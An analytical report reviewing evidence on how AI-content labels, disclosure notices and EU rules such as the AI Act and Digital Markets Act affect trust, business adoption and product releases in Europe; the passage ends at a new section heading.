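Labels on AI-made content usually make people more doubtful, sometimes even of true claims. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 1,354 people news posts with images. Labels on AI-made images reduced belief in false claims, as intended. But people also became more hesitant to believe true claims with labelled images, and more likely to believe false claims with unlabelled, human-made ones. They seem to have used the labels to judge whether the claims were true, although the labels only described how the images were made.

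AI labels may have little effect beyond making content seem less accurate. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content but has limited broader effects* (2025) reports this result from an experiment with a representative sample of UK adults. In news, the notice's level of detail matters. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) reports that not every form of AI disclosure reduced readers' trust. According to a summary of the study, around two-thirds of participants preferred detailed notices, and trust was the main influence on their decisions about subscribing.

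China offers the largest natural experiment. It has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and the video app Douyin and the social network Xiaohongshu have told creators how to apply them, according to Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025). No published study appears to have measured how views, posts or the use of AI tools on these platforms changed afterwards. Research elsewhere suggests that labelled posts can get less engagement. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of labelling by social media platforms, cites two such results from 2026 and notes that lower engagement could discourage creators from disclosing their use of AI.

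### Demand for the labelled item and for the AI tool

A notice can reduce demand for an ad or a game without reducing demand for the AI that made it, because different people buy them. Advertisers buy image generators, and they care about clicks and costs. At the click rates above, an advertiser who doesn't have to disclose AI use would choose AI over a human designer even at the same price. If disclosure were required, the AI ad would get about a third fewer clicks than a human-made one, so the advertiser would use AI only if it saved enough money to make up for the lost clicks.

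Game developers have kept adopting AI despite the notice. Bazzaz and Cooper found that the share of Steam releases that disclosed generative AI rose from 5.6% in 2024 to 10.3% in 2025, though by another count the 2025 share was about 20%. Either the loss of players is smaller than Burton estimated, or the savings from using AI are large, or developers haven't yet noticed the loss. Steam probably loses little, since a player who avoids a labelled game can buy another one there.

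Companies may also respond by changing the product instead of dropping the AI. On the car platform, the AI-labelled summary led to 38 purchases when it included weaknesses and 87 when it didn't. A platform that had to label its summaries would therefore have a strong reason to leave the weaknesses out. Shoppers would then know that AI wrote the summary but would lose its most useful part.

### Whether openness pays off over time

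Supporters of notices can reply that these studies measure only the immediate harm. Customers who discover that a company hid its use of AI may react much worse than customers who knew from the start. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, people were trusted even less when someone else exposed their AI use than when they disclosed it themselves, according to the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*. Some Steam reviewers also object to concealment. One criticised a developer for admitting only to AI-made audio when other parts of the game also looked AI-made, and said the dishonesty was the problem.

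Even if exposure loses a company more trust than disclosure, staying silent can still be the better choice. Suppose disclosure reduces customers' trust by 16% and exposure would reduce it by 24% (the second number is invented). Silence then loses less trust on average if the chance of exposure is below two-thirds, since two-thirds of 24 is 16. Players can often spot AI art, but a job applicant can hardly tell whether a program ranked their CV. Companies therefore have the weakest incentive to disclose AI where people are least able to detect it, which is a reason to require notices by law. Under such a law, a company that is exposed also faces a fine, which makes silence less attractive.

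A company that doesn't disclose its use of AI may also harm its competitors. If one bank's undisclosed chatbot causes a scandal, customers may start to suspect every bank. A compulsory notice could prevent that and protect demand across the market, even if each bank loses some customers at first. The experiments can't detect this benefit because they compare individual sellers or products.

It is also unclear whether the negative reaction to disclosure fades over time. Luo and colleagues found that experience with AI softened the reaction, which suggests that it may fade. Bazzaz and Cooper recall that players dismissed the procedurally generated worlds of *No Man's Sky* as empty and soulless in 2016, but came to accept them after years of improvements. This precedent is hopeful, but because the game itself got better, it doesn't show that people simply get used to a notice.

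None of these studies follows the same people long enough to test whether notices protect trust. Tannenbaum's trial lasted five months and showed returning visitors the same version of the site, but no version concealed that the agent was AI. A proper test would randomly vary whether new customers see a notice, let some of those who don't see one find out later, and track renewals and complaints for a year or more. In the EU, companies can no longer lawfully withhold the notice from chatbot users for such a test unless the use of AI is obvious. Researchers there can still vary the wording. *Justification for AI Use* (Grabe and Lübke, 2025) describes a planned, registered field experiment on whether a sentence explaining the benefits of an AI phone agent keeps callers on the line.

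## How rules affect businesses deciding whether to adopt AI

An employer that buys a screening tool has more at stake than a participant who rates one in an experiment. The employer pays for the tool, takes on legal duties by using it and may be held responsible for its errors.

### What managers planned after reading about the law

*Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which more than a thousand US managers read a short text about AI law and then answered questions about their plans. The managers became more concerned about ethical issues such as safety, but less inclined to adopt AI. An earlier working paper by the same four researchers, *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms’ Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019), gives detailed results.

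They recruited managers through an online survey company in August 2019 and kept 1,245 who worked in healthcare, transport or retail at firms with at least 50 employees. Everyone read that early adopters of AI were already benefiting. A comparison group then read that managers would need to think about bias, safety, privacy and transparency. The other four groups read about a law or regulator instead:

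- **A general AI law.** The proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act would make firms disclose how they built their AI systems and report the systems' effects on safety, bias and privacy to a government agency.
- **A sector regulator.** Healthcare managers read that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to approve AI products before sale. Retail managers read that the Federal Trade Commission would probably require firms to assess and disclose the effects of their AI. Transport managers read that the road safety regulator preferred voluntary guidance and wanted to remove barriers.
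- **Existing law.** Tort law, which covers compensation for harm, may already forbid negligent uses of AI, and employment law could make a firm liable for hiring decisions made with AI.
- **California's privacy law.** From 2020, firms would have to disclose how they use and store personal data.

The managers then said how many business processes they would adopt AI in over the next year, from 0 to 10 or more. The average was 3.4. The table shows how each text changed the answers relative to the comparison group. Changes in concern are in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks a result that would have less than a 5% chance of occurring if the text had no effect.

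| Text about | Processes with AI | As % of the average | Concern about safety | Concern about privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General AI law | −0.55* | −16% | +0.24* | +0.01 |
| Sector regulator | −0.39 | −11% | +0.30* | +0.09 |
| Existing law | −0.62* | −18% | +0.25* | +0.22* |
| California's privacy law | −0.44* | −13% | +0.19* | +0.23* |

The effects on concern are modest. An increase of 0.24 would move a typical manager from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. The effects on adoption are larger but imprecise. For the general law, the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 1.06 processes.

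The reminder of existing law had the largest estimated effect on adoption, although it described no new rules. Lee and colleagues suggest that the managers who received it had not been thinking about liability and were unsure how old laws apply to AI. These managers resemble the confident buyers in the model of a single purchase, who raise their estimate of the risk when a rule draws attention to it. If the managers had been underestimating their legal risk, their new plans may be better than their old ones.

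The texts also changed how managers would divide an AI budget. After reading about the general law, managers put about 3 percentage points more of the budget into developing an AI strategy and about 2 points less into training staff. The share for buying AI packages from outside suppliers, the experiment's closest measure of demand for AI products, fell by 1 to 2 points in all four groups, from an average of 15%, but each of those falls could be due to chance.

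### Whether sector rules deter firms less

Lee and colleagues concluded that rules from a sector regulator deter firms from adopting AI less than a general AI law does, but their evidence is thin. The two estimates, −0.39 and −0.55 processes, differ by only 0.16, and each is uncertain by about half a process in either direction. *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, their later Brookings summary of the published article, reports that all four texts reduced managers' intention to adopt AI.

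The sector group also mixes three very different messages, including one in which transport managers read that regulation would be light. The healthcare results are more informative. Reading about the general law reduced healthcare managers' planned adoption by about 18%, while reading about FDA approval reduced it by only about 3%, even though approval before sale is the strictest rule in the experiment. One possible reason is that approval requires most of the work from the product's maker and gives a hospital some assurance about what it is buying. But only about 110 healthcare managers read each text, so the gap could easily be chance. In retail, all four texts reduced planned adoption by roughly a quarter, which suggests that those managers reacted more to the mention of law than to its content.

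### Reading about a rule and living under one

The experiment measures how managers react to a paragraph about rules. The managers spent about seven minutes on the whole survey and had no product to inspect, no price and no lawyer to ask. A firm facing an actual new law can find out what compliance costs, and may adopt AI anyway because its competitors have. None of the texts described a certified product or promised protection to firms that comply, so the experiment tests how regulation deters businesses far more than how it reassures them, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge.

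Some of the answers are also hard to believe. All the managers were supposed to work at firms with at least 50 employees, yet 22% reported annual revenue below $1 million, or less than $20,000 per employee. About three-quarters said their firm already used machine learning, and nearly as many said it used computer vision. Random assignment should spread careless answers about equally across the groups, so they don't invalidate the overall comparison. But they weaken the finding that small firms account for most of the fall in adoption, because Lee and colleagues classified firms as small if they reported revenue below $10 million.

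### How many firms use AI, and why others do not

In surveys by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, the share of firms with at least ten employees that use AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025, according to the European Data Portal. Nearly all the growth came after 2023, when the share was 8.1%, as Gruppo TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026) reports. It reached 13.5% in 2024, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). In 2025 it ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42.0% in Denmark, although the AI Act applies in both countries.

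National figures for 2026 show continued growth. Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reports that the share of firms using AI in Germany rose from 26% to 37% in a year. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports a rise of 17 percentage points to 55% in Finland. These figures do not distinguish firms that draft emails with a chatbot from firms that rank job applicants with a high-risk system.

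Eurostat also asks firms why they don't use AI. Euronews (2026) reports the 2025 answers for firms with 50 to 249 employees. The most common reason it describes was lack of expertise (10.5%), followed by incompatibility with existing equipment, software or systems (6.4%) and cost (5.7%).

Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, analysed the same survey for 15 EU countries and 24 industries. They sorted the reasons into three groups:

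- **Mismatch:** the firm lacks expertise or suitable data, its systems are incompatible with AI, or it sees no use for AI. Close to 20% of firms gave such reasons.
- **Legal, ethical and privacy concerns:** the firm is unsure about the law, has ethical doubts or worries about data protection. Close to 10% of firms gave such reasons.
- **Cost:** AI seems too expensive. About 4% of firms gave this reason.

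These percentages are of all firms surveyed, including those that use AI. At least four in five EU firms were not using it, so roughly one non-user in nine had legal, ethical or privacy concerns.

This gives a rough upper limit on how much clearer law could directly raise adoption. If the law removed all these concerns and every firm that had them adopted AI, adoption would rise by about 10 percentage points, a large increase compared with the 20% of firms that used AI in 2025. The realistic gain is much smaller, because a law can't settle every ethical doubt and many of these firms probably also lack expertise.

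All the obstacles have become more common or held steady as AI has spread. By 2025, legal uncertainty and worries about data had become the most common obstacles after lack of expertise. A firm that has never considered AI has no reason to worry about the law on it, so legal concerns may be a sign of interest. Danish firms were the most likely to use AI in 2025, and mid-sized Danish firms were also the most likely of firms their size to report a lack of expertise.

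### Which obstacles go with low adoption

To find out which obstacles matter, Cette and colleagues estimated a regression for each industry in each country and year. In simplified form, it is

adoption = β × obstacles + γ × skills and organisation + δ × policies + θ × workers' ages + country effect + industry effect + year effect + error.

The country effect accounts for anything that makes firms in a given country, such as Denmark, keener on AI in general. The industry and year effects do the same for industries and years. The remaining variation shows whether, for example, German retailers use AI less than one would expect from Germany and retail in general, and whether they also report more obstacles.

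Across all 1,400 observations, an increase of one standard deviation in the combined obstacles was associated with a fall of 0.135 standard deviations in "extensive" adoption, the share of firms that use at least three kinds of AI. The same increase in skills (staff training and computing expertise) was associated with a somewhat larger change, a rise of 0.195 standard deviations.

The table shows the coefficients for extensive adoption when each group of obstacles has its own. An asterisk again marks the 5% level.

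| Obstacle | 2021–2025 | Average of 2021–2024 | 2025 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch | −0.12* | +0.03 | −0.27* |
| Legal, ethical and privacy concerns | −0.01 | −0.16* | +0.07 |
| Cost | −0.01 | −0.11* | +0.02 |

Until 2024, industries that worried more about law, ethics and privacy used AI less, as did those that worried more about cost. In 2025, neither link was visible, and low adoption was instead associated with mismatch. Cette and colleagues interpret this shift as a normal part of how a technology spreads, with firms first hesitating over whether they can use it safely and later struggling to make it work.

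Reports of legal uncertainty became more common over the period, so the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, does not appear to have settled firms' legal doubts. However, industries with more legal uncertainty no longer lag behind in adopting AI. This comparison is fragile because firms that report one obstacle tend to report others, which makes their effects hard to separate. When Cette and colleagues entered legal uncertainty as a separate item, its coefficient was −0.03, with a plausible range of −0.12 to +0.07.

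The regression couldn't have detected an effect of the Act because the Act applies to all 15 countries on the same dates, and the year effects absorb any change in adoption common to all of them. Cette and colleagues suggest that a clear and stable framework such as the Act could reduce hesitation, but they did not test this.

Cette and colleagues tested one kind of digital regulation. Industries that rely more on digital skills had lower AI adoption in countries where rules on digital markets were heavier in 2018. These rules concern competition, such as merger control and duties on large platforms, and have little to do with product safety. The coefficient for extensive adoption in 2025 is also implausibly large, at −2.8 standard deviations. Cette and colleagues call the finding only indicative because the countries' scores differ little and a few outliers could drive it. Strict rules on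 hiring and firing had a more robust link with low adoption in industries with high staff turnover.

### Cause and effect between obstacles and adoption

Obstacles may reduce adoption, but adoption also affects which obstacles firms report. As more firms try AI, they compete for the same specialists and discover problems with their data. This would make obstacles look less harmful than they are, because firms would report them more often where adoption is high.

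A second problem works the other way. Only firms that don't use AI can give reasons for not using it. Suppose 90 of an industry's 100 firms don't use AI, and a tenth of those worry about the law. Then 9% of all firms report the worry. If the number of non-users falls to 60 for some unrelated reason, only 6% will report it, though the remaining non-users are as worried as before. The data would show legal worry falling as adoption rose, even though neither affected the other.

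Cette and colleagues tried to deal with reverse causation by replacing each industry's reported obstacles with the average for the same industry in other countries. German retailers' use of AI cannot easily change what Spanish retailers worry about. The results stayed the same, which makes reverse causation a less likely explanation. The test is less useful for ruling out a shared cause, since retailers in both countries may have adopted AI at the same time for the same reasons.

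### What suppliers hear from customers

*“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), written for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups in September and October 2025. Most of the companies supported the aims of the EU's AI Act. The software company SAP preferred one European law to 27 national ones, and an association of small digital firms said legal certainty and consumer trust were essential to the market.

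Several suppliers nevertheless described hesitant customers. Empion, which makes AI for human resources, said many users were afraid to deploy AI in case it later turned out not to comply. But Empion added that it was still closing deals because it could answer customers' questions. Another interviewee gave the example of a small manufacturer that might want a camera to stop a machine when a worker's facial expression signals danger. The manufacturer might not know whether EU law allows this, while a company the size of Daimler can ask its compliance department.

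Uncertainty also leads customers to favour large suppliers. Jungheinrich, which makes forklift trucks and buys AI tools, thought that Adobe and Microsoft took their obligations seriously but saw major shortcomings among smaller vendors. If other buyers agree, the Act could increase demand for well-known products and reduce it for unknown ones, much as a label does in the experiments with consumers.

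Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common any of this is. The German AI Association supported the study, and suppliers who want lighter rules have a reason to stress their customers' fears. When they gave their accounts, the law's main duties were also less than a year away, and the technical standards that would explain those duties were not yet available.

### Certification in procurement

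If certification reassures businesses, buyers are likely to start asking for it. The obvious candidate is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, because outside bodies can certify that a company meets it. There appear to be no published figures on how many tenders require it or whether certified suppliers win more contracts.

Hacker and colleagues interviewed suppliers whose buyers wanted blanket promises of legal compliance. Tiplu, which sells software that helps doctors write letters, had seen tenders asking suppliers to promise that a product "currently and in the future meets all legal requirements that may apply". Customers' compliance and data protection officers had also begun to ask how Tiplu was handling the Act, though Tiplu's head of compliance thought buyers still had little expertise.

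Such a clause moves legal risk to the supplier, as a warranty does, but gives the buyer no information about the product. Because suppliers can't estimate the cost of laws that don't exist yet, a careful one may raise its price or decline to bid, while a careless one signs anyway. A certificate would give buyers better information, but one for ISO/IEC 42001 would cover the company's management rather than the fairness of a particular screening tool. In conjoint experiments by Kahdan and colleagues, people judging high-risk uses put more trust in a certificate for the application itself.

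### Whether clear rules bring back hesitant firms

Uncertainty can stop a firm from buying even when the purchase is worthwhile on average. Suppose a screening tool would save an employer €40,000 after the licence fee, and complying with the law will cost either €10,000 or €50,000, with equal probability. The employer can't escape that cost once it has bought the tool. Buying now would bring an average gain of €10,000.

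If the employer waits a year for official guidance, it can buy the tool if compliance turns out to cost €10,000 and decline if it costs €50,000. Even if the delay loses it €4,000 of savings, it gains €26,000 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of €13,000, so it waits.

Clear rules can therefore persuade firms to adopt AI when unclear rules would deter them, but only if compliance is cheap enough. Without any rule, this employer would have bought the tool at once. Supporters of regulation can reply that having no rule is rarely an option, because existing law on negligence and discrimination already applies to AI. Lee and colleagues make a similar argument. Reminders of existing law deterred managers about as much as the general AI law did, so they suggest that clearer rules could increase adoption overall. That would follow if the new law replaced the old uncertainty, but a law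 that adds duties and leaves the old liability in place could deter firms more than the old liability alone.

The direct evidence that clearer rules encourage adoption is weak. The managers' experiment did not compare clear and unclear versions of the same rule. The small effect of FDA approval in healthcare and the weakening link between legal worries and low adoption are both consistent with the idea, but each has other explanations. The interviews support the idea most directly, since companies asked for guidance, templates and standards more than for repeal. They also complained about the cost of documentation, which clearer guidance would reduce but not remove.

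The EU's decision to postpone the high-risk duties to December 2027 has mixed effects on employers deciding whether to adopt AI screening tools. It gives the standards bodies time to finish and lets bold employers use the tools for longer without the duties. But cautious employers waiting to learn the cost of compliance may now wait longer. Some civil society groups opposed a delay for a related reason, fearing that it would reduce the pressure and lead to the same debate a year later.

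How much a firm gains from clear guidance depends on how much compliance work it already does. The online bank N26 estimated that the Act's conformity assessment overlaps by about 90% with German banking rules, so such a bank might learn from clear guidance that it has already done most of the required work. A start-up with no compliance staff might learn from the same guidance that it has to hire some.

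## What has happened in Europe since the AI Act

Critics of European regulation often point to AI products that reach Europe late or never. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a UK-based research organisation, counted such cases among 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Its study, *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026, found that 11% of the releases reached the EU later than the US or not at all. For the UK, the figure was 7%. Regulation was the main cause in most cases, and the law responsible was usually data protection law. The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of these cases.

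### Why some models arrived late

The researchers compared each release with the US release, then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any delay or absence. They counted 68 cases, apparently counting a model twice if it was delayed or missing in both the EU and the UK, since 11% of 375 is about 41 and 7% is about 26. They named regulation as the main cause in 56 cases and something else, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product, in nine. The other three had no clear main cause. If regulation explains the same share of cases in the EU as in the whole sample, it delayed or blocked about 9% of releases there.

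The researchers call these judgements tentative, and a main cause may not be the only one. Public sources depend heavily on what companies choose to say. A company with a half-finished product may prefer to blame a regulator, especially if it is lobbying for lighter rules, while another may keep quiet about its legal problems. Public sources can also miss short delays, which may be why *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) gives the EU figure as "at least 11%".

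Training on personal data caused the most trouble, and models that handle images, audio or live video faced more obstacles than text models. Meta had the highest rates of any company, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) describes one delay in June 2024, when Meta was under scrutiny by the Irish regulator and said it could not bring upgrades of its Llama AI to Europe for the time being, citing compliance with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Meta raises the group's average. If it made a quarter of the 375 releases, for example, the EU rate for the other three companies would be about 6%.

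The AI Act could have delayed little in this period. Its duties for general-purpose models applied in only the last ten of the 96 months, and the European Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until August 2026. Most of the eight years had passed before the EU adopted the Act, so it is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap between the EU and the UK, which has similar data protection law but no AI Act. The researchers think the more likely reasons are that EU regulators enforced data protection law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applies to language models.

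The GovAI researchers measured release dates, not use, although Markeviciute's article opens with the claim that data protection rules are "stalling AI adoption". Delays in release can differ a lot from delays in use. When Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was the highest-ranked model in the world, people in the EU waited 71 days longer than Americans for the web app. But developers in the EU could build on the model from the first day, so Europeans could use it through other companies' products. They could also use a rival chatbot while they waited. The 11% figure also gives a minor model the same weight as a flagship, and a short delay the same weight as a permanent absence.

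Delays have become rarer. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies brought every publicly released model to the EU and the UK without delay. Companies may have become more commercial, with experienced compliance teams and more to gain from selling everywhere. Or regulators may have made the law clearer, which would support the argument that clear rules bring back hesitant suppliers. The researchers mention both explanations, and the release dates are consistent with either.

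By 2026, US policy may have been a bigger obstacle than European regulation. Companies offered some models, including Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5 Cyber, only to selected organisations. US export controls at one point led Anthropic to pull both Mythos and its widely available model Fable.

### The dispute over Siri AI

Apple, which is not among the four companies, announced the best-known recent case about a week after GovAI's period ended. On 8 June 2026 it said that people in the EU would not get Siri AI, the rebuilt version of its voice assistant, on iPhones and iPads when the next versions of their operating systems came out. It would also be missing from Apple Watches, which need a paired iPhone that has it.

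Apple blamed the delay of Siri AI in the EU on the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law that requires the largest technology platforms to give rivals access on equal terms. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple argued that under the European Commission's reading of the law, it would have to let any rival assistant read users' private data and control their other apps as soon as Siri AI launched. It pointed out that attackers can hijack AI systems to steal passwords and photos. Apple had designed an intermediary, Trusted System Agent, to give rivals the same capabilities safely. It proposed to launch Siri AI at once and phase in the intermediary over 18 months, but the Commission refused.

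Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied the next day that "absolutely nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from introducing new products", according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). Regnier said Apple had asked for an 18-month exemption instead of looking for a compliant solution, and that other AI agents would not have had an equal chance of being chosen by iPhone users during that time.

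The two sides therefore agree that Apple wanted 18 months in which Siri AI would have better access than rival assistants, and that the Commission refused. They disagree about whether safety required rivals to wait. Apple knows more about the risks, but it would also gain from a head start, since people who get used to one assistant may not bother to try another. Outsiders can't settle the question without seeing the technical proposals.

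It is much clearer that the law at issue is the DMA. Apple does offer Siri AI in the EU on Macs and on its Vision Pro headset. The DMA covers the operating systems of iPhones and iPads but not Macs, whereas the AI Act and data protection law apply to software on all of them. If either of those laws had been the obstacle, Apple would presumably have kept Siri AI off Macs as well. The case therefore doesn't support critics of AI safety rules. Apple says that a competition rule would make AI less safe, which is almost the reverse of their complaint.

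The dispute continued into December 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, and Apple's Tim Cook held a video call on 30 June (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks*), but no launch date followed. An official contrasted Apple with Google, whose changes to Android had prompted the Commission to open a formal consultation on how Google could comply (MacRumors, 2026).

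The dispute has spread to a second product, HomeView, a $299 smart home display that went on sale on 13 November in seven countries, including the UK and the US, but not in the EU. According to Thesis9's *Why Can’t You Buy Apple HomeView in the EU?* (2026), Apple chose not to sell it there because much of what it does depends on a paired iPhone or iPad with Siri AI. A rule that keeps one AI feature off the market can also keep out other products that depend on it, which a count of delayed language models would miss.

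Without Siri AI, some Europeans may use rival assistants more, which would lower Apple's share of the market but not change total AI use much. Researchers could check this by comparing how the use of other assistants on iPhones changed in the EU and in the UK, where Siri AI is available.

### Reactions before the rules apply

Suppliers may react to the AI Act before it applies to them, or even when it doesn't apply at all. In 2024, OpenAI launched a new ChatGPT feature later in the EU than elsewhere, and the press pointed to the Act's ban on AI that infers emotions. That ban covers only workplaces and education, and it had not yet taken effect. Taylor Wessing found the connection ambiguous and noted that OpenAI announced an EU-wide launch that October. If the ban did cause the delay, it was because its scope was uncertain, and a clear statement from the Commission might have prevented the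 delay.

Health technology is a good place to look for early reactions, because medical devices take years to develop and a company that fears the rules of 2028 may change its plans long before then. *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) compares the periods before and after the EU announced the Act, using six years of public data on regulatory approvals of AI medical devices, patent filings for AI health products, and venture capital for AI health start-ups and smaller firms in the EU. Its sources include the US Food and Drug Administration, a European register of health AI and the World Intellectual Property Organization's patent database.

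They found no lasting, statistically significant change, except that the average differed between EU and non-EU countries in data from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. These are probably the venture capital figures, since the other sources cover approvals and patents. This is weak evidence that the Act did harm, because a difference in averages does not show that the gap widened after the announcement. Investment in EU start-ups could have been lower than elsewhere for many years.

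The main result is reassuring about the announcement, but it cannot rule out moderate effects. Suppose regulators approved 120 devices in the three years before the announcement. Chance alone could easily make the total for the next three years 30 higher or lower, so a true fall of 15% would be hard to detect. Approvals also respond slowly, because many of the devices approved soon after an announcement were already in development. Patent filings and investment should react sooner, so they are more informative. Because the duties for AI in medical devices have not begun, Graham and Nur Akcan could test whether companies feared the rules but could not measure the cost of following them.

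A before-and-after comparison can also mislead if something else changes at the same time, and interest in AI grew greatly over these years. If the Act discouraged some projects while better technology encouraged others, the two effects could cancel out and leave approvals and patents unchanged.

### What developers write about the Act

The duties for general-purpose models already apply, so their effects should be visible among developers. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models, datasets and small demonstration apps. Their search covered more than 4.2 million description pages, a million discussions and 73 million records of changes, up to September 2026. After discarding false matches, many caused by the code "aia" for the Arosi language, they found that 1,394 description pages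 (about one in 3,000), 41 discussions and 132 change records mentioned the Act.

Developers may have good reasons for saying so little. The duties apply to suppliers of general-purpose models, and many of the projects on Hugging Face are datasets or demonstration apps. Free open-source models below the "systemic risk" level need only a copyright policy and a summary of their training data. Companies may also handle legal matters outside the platform. Still, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues contrast this silence with data protection law, where they say statements of compliance are common.

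The silence matters for the trust argument because suppliers who thought compliance won customers would advertise it, and few seem to. Of the 1,394 description pages, 1,129 contain a statement about compliance or responsibility, but it is typically only a sentence or a paragraph, with little on how the developer complied. Some of these statements pass responsibility to whoever uses the model. A business that reads one learns that it will carry the legal risk itself, which is a reason to want the model less.

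A few of the mentions show the Act affecting supply or demand directly. One developer retired two image generators, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, partly to tidy up its range and partly "to get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements". The loss is small because the models were old, but it shows a gap in GovAI's method. Comparing Europe with the US would show no effect of European law if a supplier withdraws a model everywhere, redesigns it worldwide or never builds it.

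The Act has created a small market for compliance tools. Of the 171 demonstration apps whose descriptions mention the Act, 75 help others comply, for example by checking documentation or classifying risks. The number of people who use them is unknown. The owner of one dataset argued that the Act's duties and most companies' purchasing policies make a collection of text without a licence "unusable without an audit". If business buyers agree, some already choose what to buy based on how well it is documented, but this is one developer's opinion and concerns legal risk more than safety.

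The platform also shows little sign of public alarm. Fifteen of the 41 discussions accuse someone of breaking the Act, but one user started ten of them, and others reported that user as spam in three.

### Enforcement and trust so far

When the Commission gained the power to fine suppliers of general-purpose models in August 2026, compliance was patchy, according to AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. AIAL, an Irish research group, looked at the summaries of training data that the Act requires suppliers to publish. Twenty were still missing, and several others were too vague to show which models they covered. Google had published a single document for a family of models that it had trained in significantly different ways, while Anthropic and Mistral had published separate summaries for models within a family.

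A firm that builds a screening tool on one of these models can learn more from a separate summary than from a shared one. But missing and vague summaries also give buyers a reason to doubt that suppliers take the law seriously. In the simulations by Alalawi and colleagues, enforcement built trust most reliably when users could see the regulator's record. In Europe that record is short, because enforcement powers have existed for only four months, and most Europeans polled in late 2024 and early 2025 had not heard of any AI law.

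There is little evidence that the Act has raised trust. Hacker and colleagues grouped some responses from their interviews and workshop under the theme "Reliable, Trustworthy Standard", so at least some participants thought the Act could serve as one, but they did not report that customers had bought more because of it. The only before-and-after figures on opinion show Germans' confidence in AI regulation falling between 2022 and 2024, but they predate the Act's first bans.

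### How to test the high-risk rules

Nobody can measure the effects of the Act's high-risk duties until those duties begin. Even then, the data will be hard to interpret, partly because the exemption for older designs may lead suppliers to rush out new tools just before the deadline. Suppose suppliers normally launch ten screening tools a month but bring the launches planned for December 2027 and January 2028 forward to November. There would be 30 launches in November and none in the next two months. Comparing those months would wrongly suggest that the Act had destroyed the market, even though the total number of launches had not changed.

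Since the duties start on the same day throughout the EU, researchers need a comparison outside it, such as the UK. But the job market or the price of computing, for example, could change in only one of the two places. Researchers can account for some of these changes by comparing high-risk ranking tools with exempt tools, such as interview schedulers. The table shows invented figures for the share of employers using each type of tool.

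| Employers using the tool | 2027 | 2029 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, ranking | 20% | 26% | +6 |
| EU, scheduling | 30% | 40% | +10 |
| UK, ranking | 22% | 31% | +9 |
| UK, scheduling | 32% | 41% | +9 |

Someone who looked only at ranking tools in the EU would conclude that use rose by 6 points under the new duties. But in the EU, ranking tools grew by 4 points less than scheduling tools, while in the UK the two grew equally. The estimated effect of the duties is therefore

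(6 − 10) − (9 − 9) = −4 percentage points.

This calculation assumes that, without the duties, the gap between the two kinds of tool would have changed equally in the EU and the UK. Researchers could check whether the changes were equal in the years before 2027. They would also have to watch for employers who replace a ranking tool with a scheduling tool because of the Act. If 1% of EU employers did this, use of ranking tools would fall by one percentage point and use of scheduling tools would rise by one, so the calculation would show a two-point loss when the real loss was one point.

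The Act may influence the UK too. Nearly half of the companies that cite the Act in their governance disclosures have no legal duty to follow it, according to Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026). If suppliers sell the same compliant ranking tool in London and Paris, any effect on price or trust would appear in both places, and comparing them would largely fail to show it.

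Even with a reliable estimate of −4 points, researchers would need prices to tell whether employers had stopped wanting ranking tools or had fewer to choose from. If use and prices both rose relative to tools that the Act leaves alone, demand must have risen, because higher costs alone would have reduced use. If both fell, demand must have fallen, perhaps because the Act's duties take up employers' staff time. If use fell and prices rose, that would suggest higher costs or fewer suppliers, although demand could have changed too. The prices should be for tools of similar quality, since better tools may cost more regardless of the Act.

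Researchers could test whether the Act affects demand through trust by comparing countries that begin enforcing it at different times. Member states have been slow to set up their supervisory authorities, so inspections will probably start earlier in some countries than in others. If visible enforcement reassures employers, use of high-risk tools should grow faster, relative to exempt tools, in countries where inspections have begun. Countries that are quick to inspect may also be quick to adopt AI, so researchers would learn more from when growth in use changes than from how much each country uses the tools.

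EU negotiators agreed on 7 May 2026 to postpone the high-risk duties, the newsletter AI Central reported. If fear of the duties had been holding employers back, EU orders for ranking tools should have risen after the deal, relative to both EU orders for scheduling tools and UK orders for ranking tools. This could now be tested with suppliers' sales records. The comparison should start before the six months of negotiations began, because some employers may have expected the delay and ordered before the deal.

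## What liability rules do to buyers, professionals and suppliers

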